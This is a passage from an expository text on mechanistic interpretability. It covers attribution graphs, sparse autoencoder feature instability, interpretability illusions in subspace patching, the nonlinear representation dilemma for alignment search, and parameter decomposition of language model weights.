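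In the cancelling example, an attribution graph would show the helpful write and the eraser's response as separate edges. It would miss the effect in the normalisation example, because it holds the divisor fixed, and it would miss the backup, which is inactive on the normal run. The graph shows how the active features produced this output, given where the heads attended, but not what the model would do if one of those features were missing.

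Fixing the attention weights leaves out a large part of routing. In the acronym graph, the word "National" has little influence, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where heads attend. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) adds this part by explaining attention in terms of pairs of features. If each state is a sum of features, an attention score is a sum of terms, each involving one feature at the current position and one at the position attended to.

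*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) also looks for what causes a head to attend where it does. Its method, ACC++, uses a single run to find the low-dimensional signals responsible, without a transcoder or patching. This avoids the transcoder's errors, but a backup head that wrote nothing during that run would probably still be missing from the circuit.

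## When several explanations fit the same states

An attribution graph divides credit among features, so someone has to choose the features first. The states do not settle that choice. Take three unit vectors in a plane, u₁, u₂ and u₃, at 120° to one another. They add up to zero, so adding the same amount c of each changes nothing:

u₁ = (1 + c) u₁ + c u₂ + c u₃

The amounts (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) therefore describe the same state. The same problem arises whenever there are more directions than dimensions, as in superposition.

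A sparse autoencoder (SAE) would give (1, 0, 0), because it is trained to use few directions. This assumes that few features are present at once. If three earlier components had written 2, 1 and 1 for unrelated reasons, the SAE would find one feature instead of three, and a researcher could not detect the mistake from the state alone.

An SAE also has to learn the directions, and more than one set may fit the data equally well. If the states fill a plane evenly, for example, any two perpendicular axes describe them equally well. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on one MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features.

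The disagreement may matter less than this figure suggests. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the features that recur across runs contribute most to reconstructing states and preserving the model's predictions. The others mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. They do not recur individually, but they cluster in low-dimensional subspaces that do, so different runs often find the same subspace but with different axes.

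The features an SAE finds also depend on its size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that small SAEs miss features that larger ones find, while the features of larger SAEs often break down into combinations of features from smaller ones. They suggest choosing a size that suits the task. Error correction, if models do it, would be evidence from the model itself that some directions are special.

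### Patching a direction the model does not use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that changing the state along a direction can change a model's behaviour even if the model does not normally use that direction. An intervention that changes behaviour therefore does not settle which explanation is correct.

One example is a tiny network that turns a number x into three hidden values, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Only h₃ carries the signal to the output. h₁ also varies with the input, but the output doesn't depend on it. h₂ would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero.

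Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). We patch in the value from an input of 5, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves h₃ unchanged. The patch adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂, giving (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching h₃ would give the same output. The patch carried the difference between the inputs from h₁ to the output through h₂, a route the network never uses.

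Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, on the task of completing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They looked for the signal that determines which name the mover heads avoid. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction that changes the answer as intended when patched. They applied it to the MLP in layer 8 (counting from zero) and to the residual stream just after it. The MLP's 3,072 neurons write to a 768-dimensional stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activity have no effect on the rest of the model.

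| What they patched | Fall in the correct name's lead |
|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP's neurons | 46.7% |
| The same, without the part that has no effect | 13.5% |
| All of the MLP's neurons | −8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same, without the part the mover heads cannot read | 127.5% |

A fall of 100% would leave the two names level on average. Removing the part of the MLP direction that cannot influence the output eliminated most of the direction's effect, and patching the whole MLP slightly helped the correct name. The residual stream direction kept much more of its effect. Makelov and colleagues recommend using DAS on the stream because everything that earlier layers write at a position must pass through it, so no signal can bypass the patch.

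In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, object to calling this an illusion. They point out that even h₃ fails the test of removing the part with no effect, because patching along what remains moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the way to 5.

That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, patching along it moves the output all the way to 5, but so does patching along what remains of the illusory direction. Either way, the test cannot show which direction the toy network uses. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions instead of one.

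Wu and colleagues also note that patching the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of GPT-2's answers, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their original paper that several components share the signal, so a component that shifts the answer only partway still matters.

It is harder to say what would make one description the true one. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the toy network's hidden values can make the illusory direction the one that carries the signal. GPT-2's MLP might likewise contain two subspaces that both carry the name signal and cancel each other. They think this unlikely, partly because they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. Either way, the random-weights result means that a successful patch inside an MLP is poor evidence that the MLP learned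 to carry the signal.

### When any algorithm fits

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is one way to test a whole algorithm as an explanation. Researchers propose an algorithm with intermediate variables, such as "which name came first", and look for those variables in the network. A reversible map converts each state into new coordinates, some of which stand for a variable. Researchers replace those coordinates with their values from another prompt, convert the result back to a state and run the remaining layers. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network then gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

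DAS allows only linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They prove that a perfect match then exists between any algorithm for a task and any network, given five premises:

1. One can list all the possible inputs, as is true of text.
2. The network is injective at every layer, as transformers are with probability one at initialisation.
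3. At every layer, each possible output has some state that would produce it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the order the algorithm computes them.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the map can work as a lookup table. Each state identifies its prompt, so the map can look up the prompt, work out the variable's value and place it in the chosen coordinates, leaving the prompt's identity in the others. Changing the value then creates a combination of value and identity that no prompt produces. The map can send that combination to any unused state, and by premise 3 at least one unused state gives the required answer. The map, rather than the network, is therefore carrying out the algorithm.

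The match has also been found in experiments. Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear maps on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using the name task. The maps aligned the algorithm with every model, although only the two larger ones learn the task. The alignment was almost perfect even in models with random weights, which fail premise 5. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear maps did much worse at the third layer than at earlier layers, which suggested that the variables were easier to find early in the network. This difference disappeared with nonlinear maps.

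Preserving more information therefore makes an unrestricted test weaker. If a layer gave two prompts the same state, no map could recover a variable that differs between them, so an algorithm that needs the variable at that layer would fail the test. An injective network gives different prompts different states, so explanations can't be ruled out this way. The same problem led to the dispute over how powerful a probe should be.

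One remedy is to allow only linear maps. As the 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own, while the most complex map was nearly perfect from the start. This suggests that the linear maps reflected something the model had learned. But they sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also have learned part of the task.

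However, this remedy assumes that the model stores variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks do. This gives the assumption some support, but researchers who search mainly with linear maps are unlikely to find exceptions.

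Another remedy is to test the map on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. This problem had not appeared on new prompts with familiar names, so the result depends on how much the test inputs differ from the training inputs. A map can also fail to generalise because it had too little training data, even if the proposed algorithm is right.

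Sutter and colleagues also suggest weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity, but they know of no principled way to balance the two. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) avoids choosing an algorithm by estimating whether two models share an interpretation without first finding one. Its method therefore cannot identify the shared interpretation.

### Counting explanations in small networks

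Ambiguity remains even without such powerful maps. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trained networks so small that all or nearly all possible explanations could be checked. Its main example computes a XOR b with two hidden layers of three neurons each. Simpler logic gates can be combined to compute XOR in several ways, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

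They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and found 85. On average, a circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in 535.8 ways that were consistent with their activations. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

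Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding functions beyond about four did not reduce it further.

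Méloux and colleagues reach these totals partly by counting two explanations as incompatible when they place the same algorithm in different neurons, which would often make little practical difference. But the two algorithms that passed are different accounts of how the network computes XOR. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

It is hard to know how far this applies to language models, which have to handle far more varied inputs. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

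Several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is only to predict or control the model. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. If a unique explanation matters, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring a justification for leaving parts of the network out of an explanation.

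### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition uses a criterion of this kind to divide a model's weights, without assuming that heads or layers are the right units. Avoiding that assumption seems sensible for attention, since Wu and colleagues found that patching any single head in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small did not transfer the name signal, but patching several together did.

The method splits each weight matrix into a sum of pieces, each of which reads along one direction and writes along one direction. More than one split can give the same matrix. For example, the matrix that leaves every vector in a plane unchanged can be split along any two perpendicular axes. The method therefore also requires that the pieces be simple, that each input need as few of them as possible, and that wholly or partly removing any combination of the pieces an input doesn't need leave the output unchanged.

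The last requirement excludes explanations that only memorise the data. Such an explanation could use a separate set of weights for every training text, each giving the right output for that text alone. Each set would work with all the others switched off, but would fail once some of them were switched on. The requirement also means that two pieces which cancel each other both count as needed, because removing only one would change the output.

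*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) tested randomly chosen removals and recovered known mechanisms in toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) added a search for the most damaging removals and applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition allowed up to 38,912 pieces. The model used about 10,000 of them overall and an average of 205 at each position.

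Most of the attention pieces Bushnaq and colleagues examined were spread over several heads. One query piece and one key piece together made several heads attend to recent tokens, and removing the query piece greatly reduced that attention. When they varied the pieces available from half to four times the usual number, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features kept growing with the space available.

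The decomposition is still approximate. Keeping just the pieces that the method marked as needed raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, about the loss the original model had reached after 12% of its training compute. Removing some combinations of the pieces marked as unneeded also damages the model's predictions. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40.2. Some of this may be unavoidable, because the search can add up many small interference effects that would almost never combine in practice.

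The size of an explanation also depends on how strict the test is. For the prompt "< u , v", which the model continues with ">", Bushnaq and colleagues found a circuit of only 14 pieces that gave the right answer when all the other pieces were removed. It failed completely when they searched for damaging combinations of pieces. Circuits that withstood such a search were much larger, with 162 pieces even for a slightly shorter prompt.

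They also edited a piece that responds to the start of emoticons so that it wrote towards the letter "o", and the model began to predict surprised faces. This is evidence that the piece does what they thought, although they chose an easy case. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples also produced the same change with fewer side effects.

None of this yet gives a unique decomposition. Even if the number of pieces stays steady, separate runs may find different ones, and the result depends on how one defines simplicity. Bushnaq and colleagues limit each piece to one reading direction and one writing direction, and penalise pieces needed for many inputs. They say they have no general measure of how simple a piece's computation is, and a different measure could lead to a different division of the same weights.
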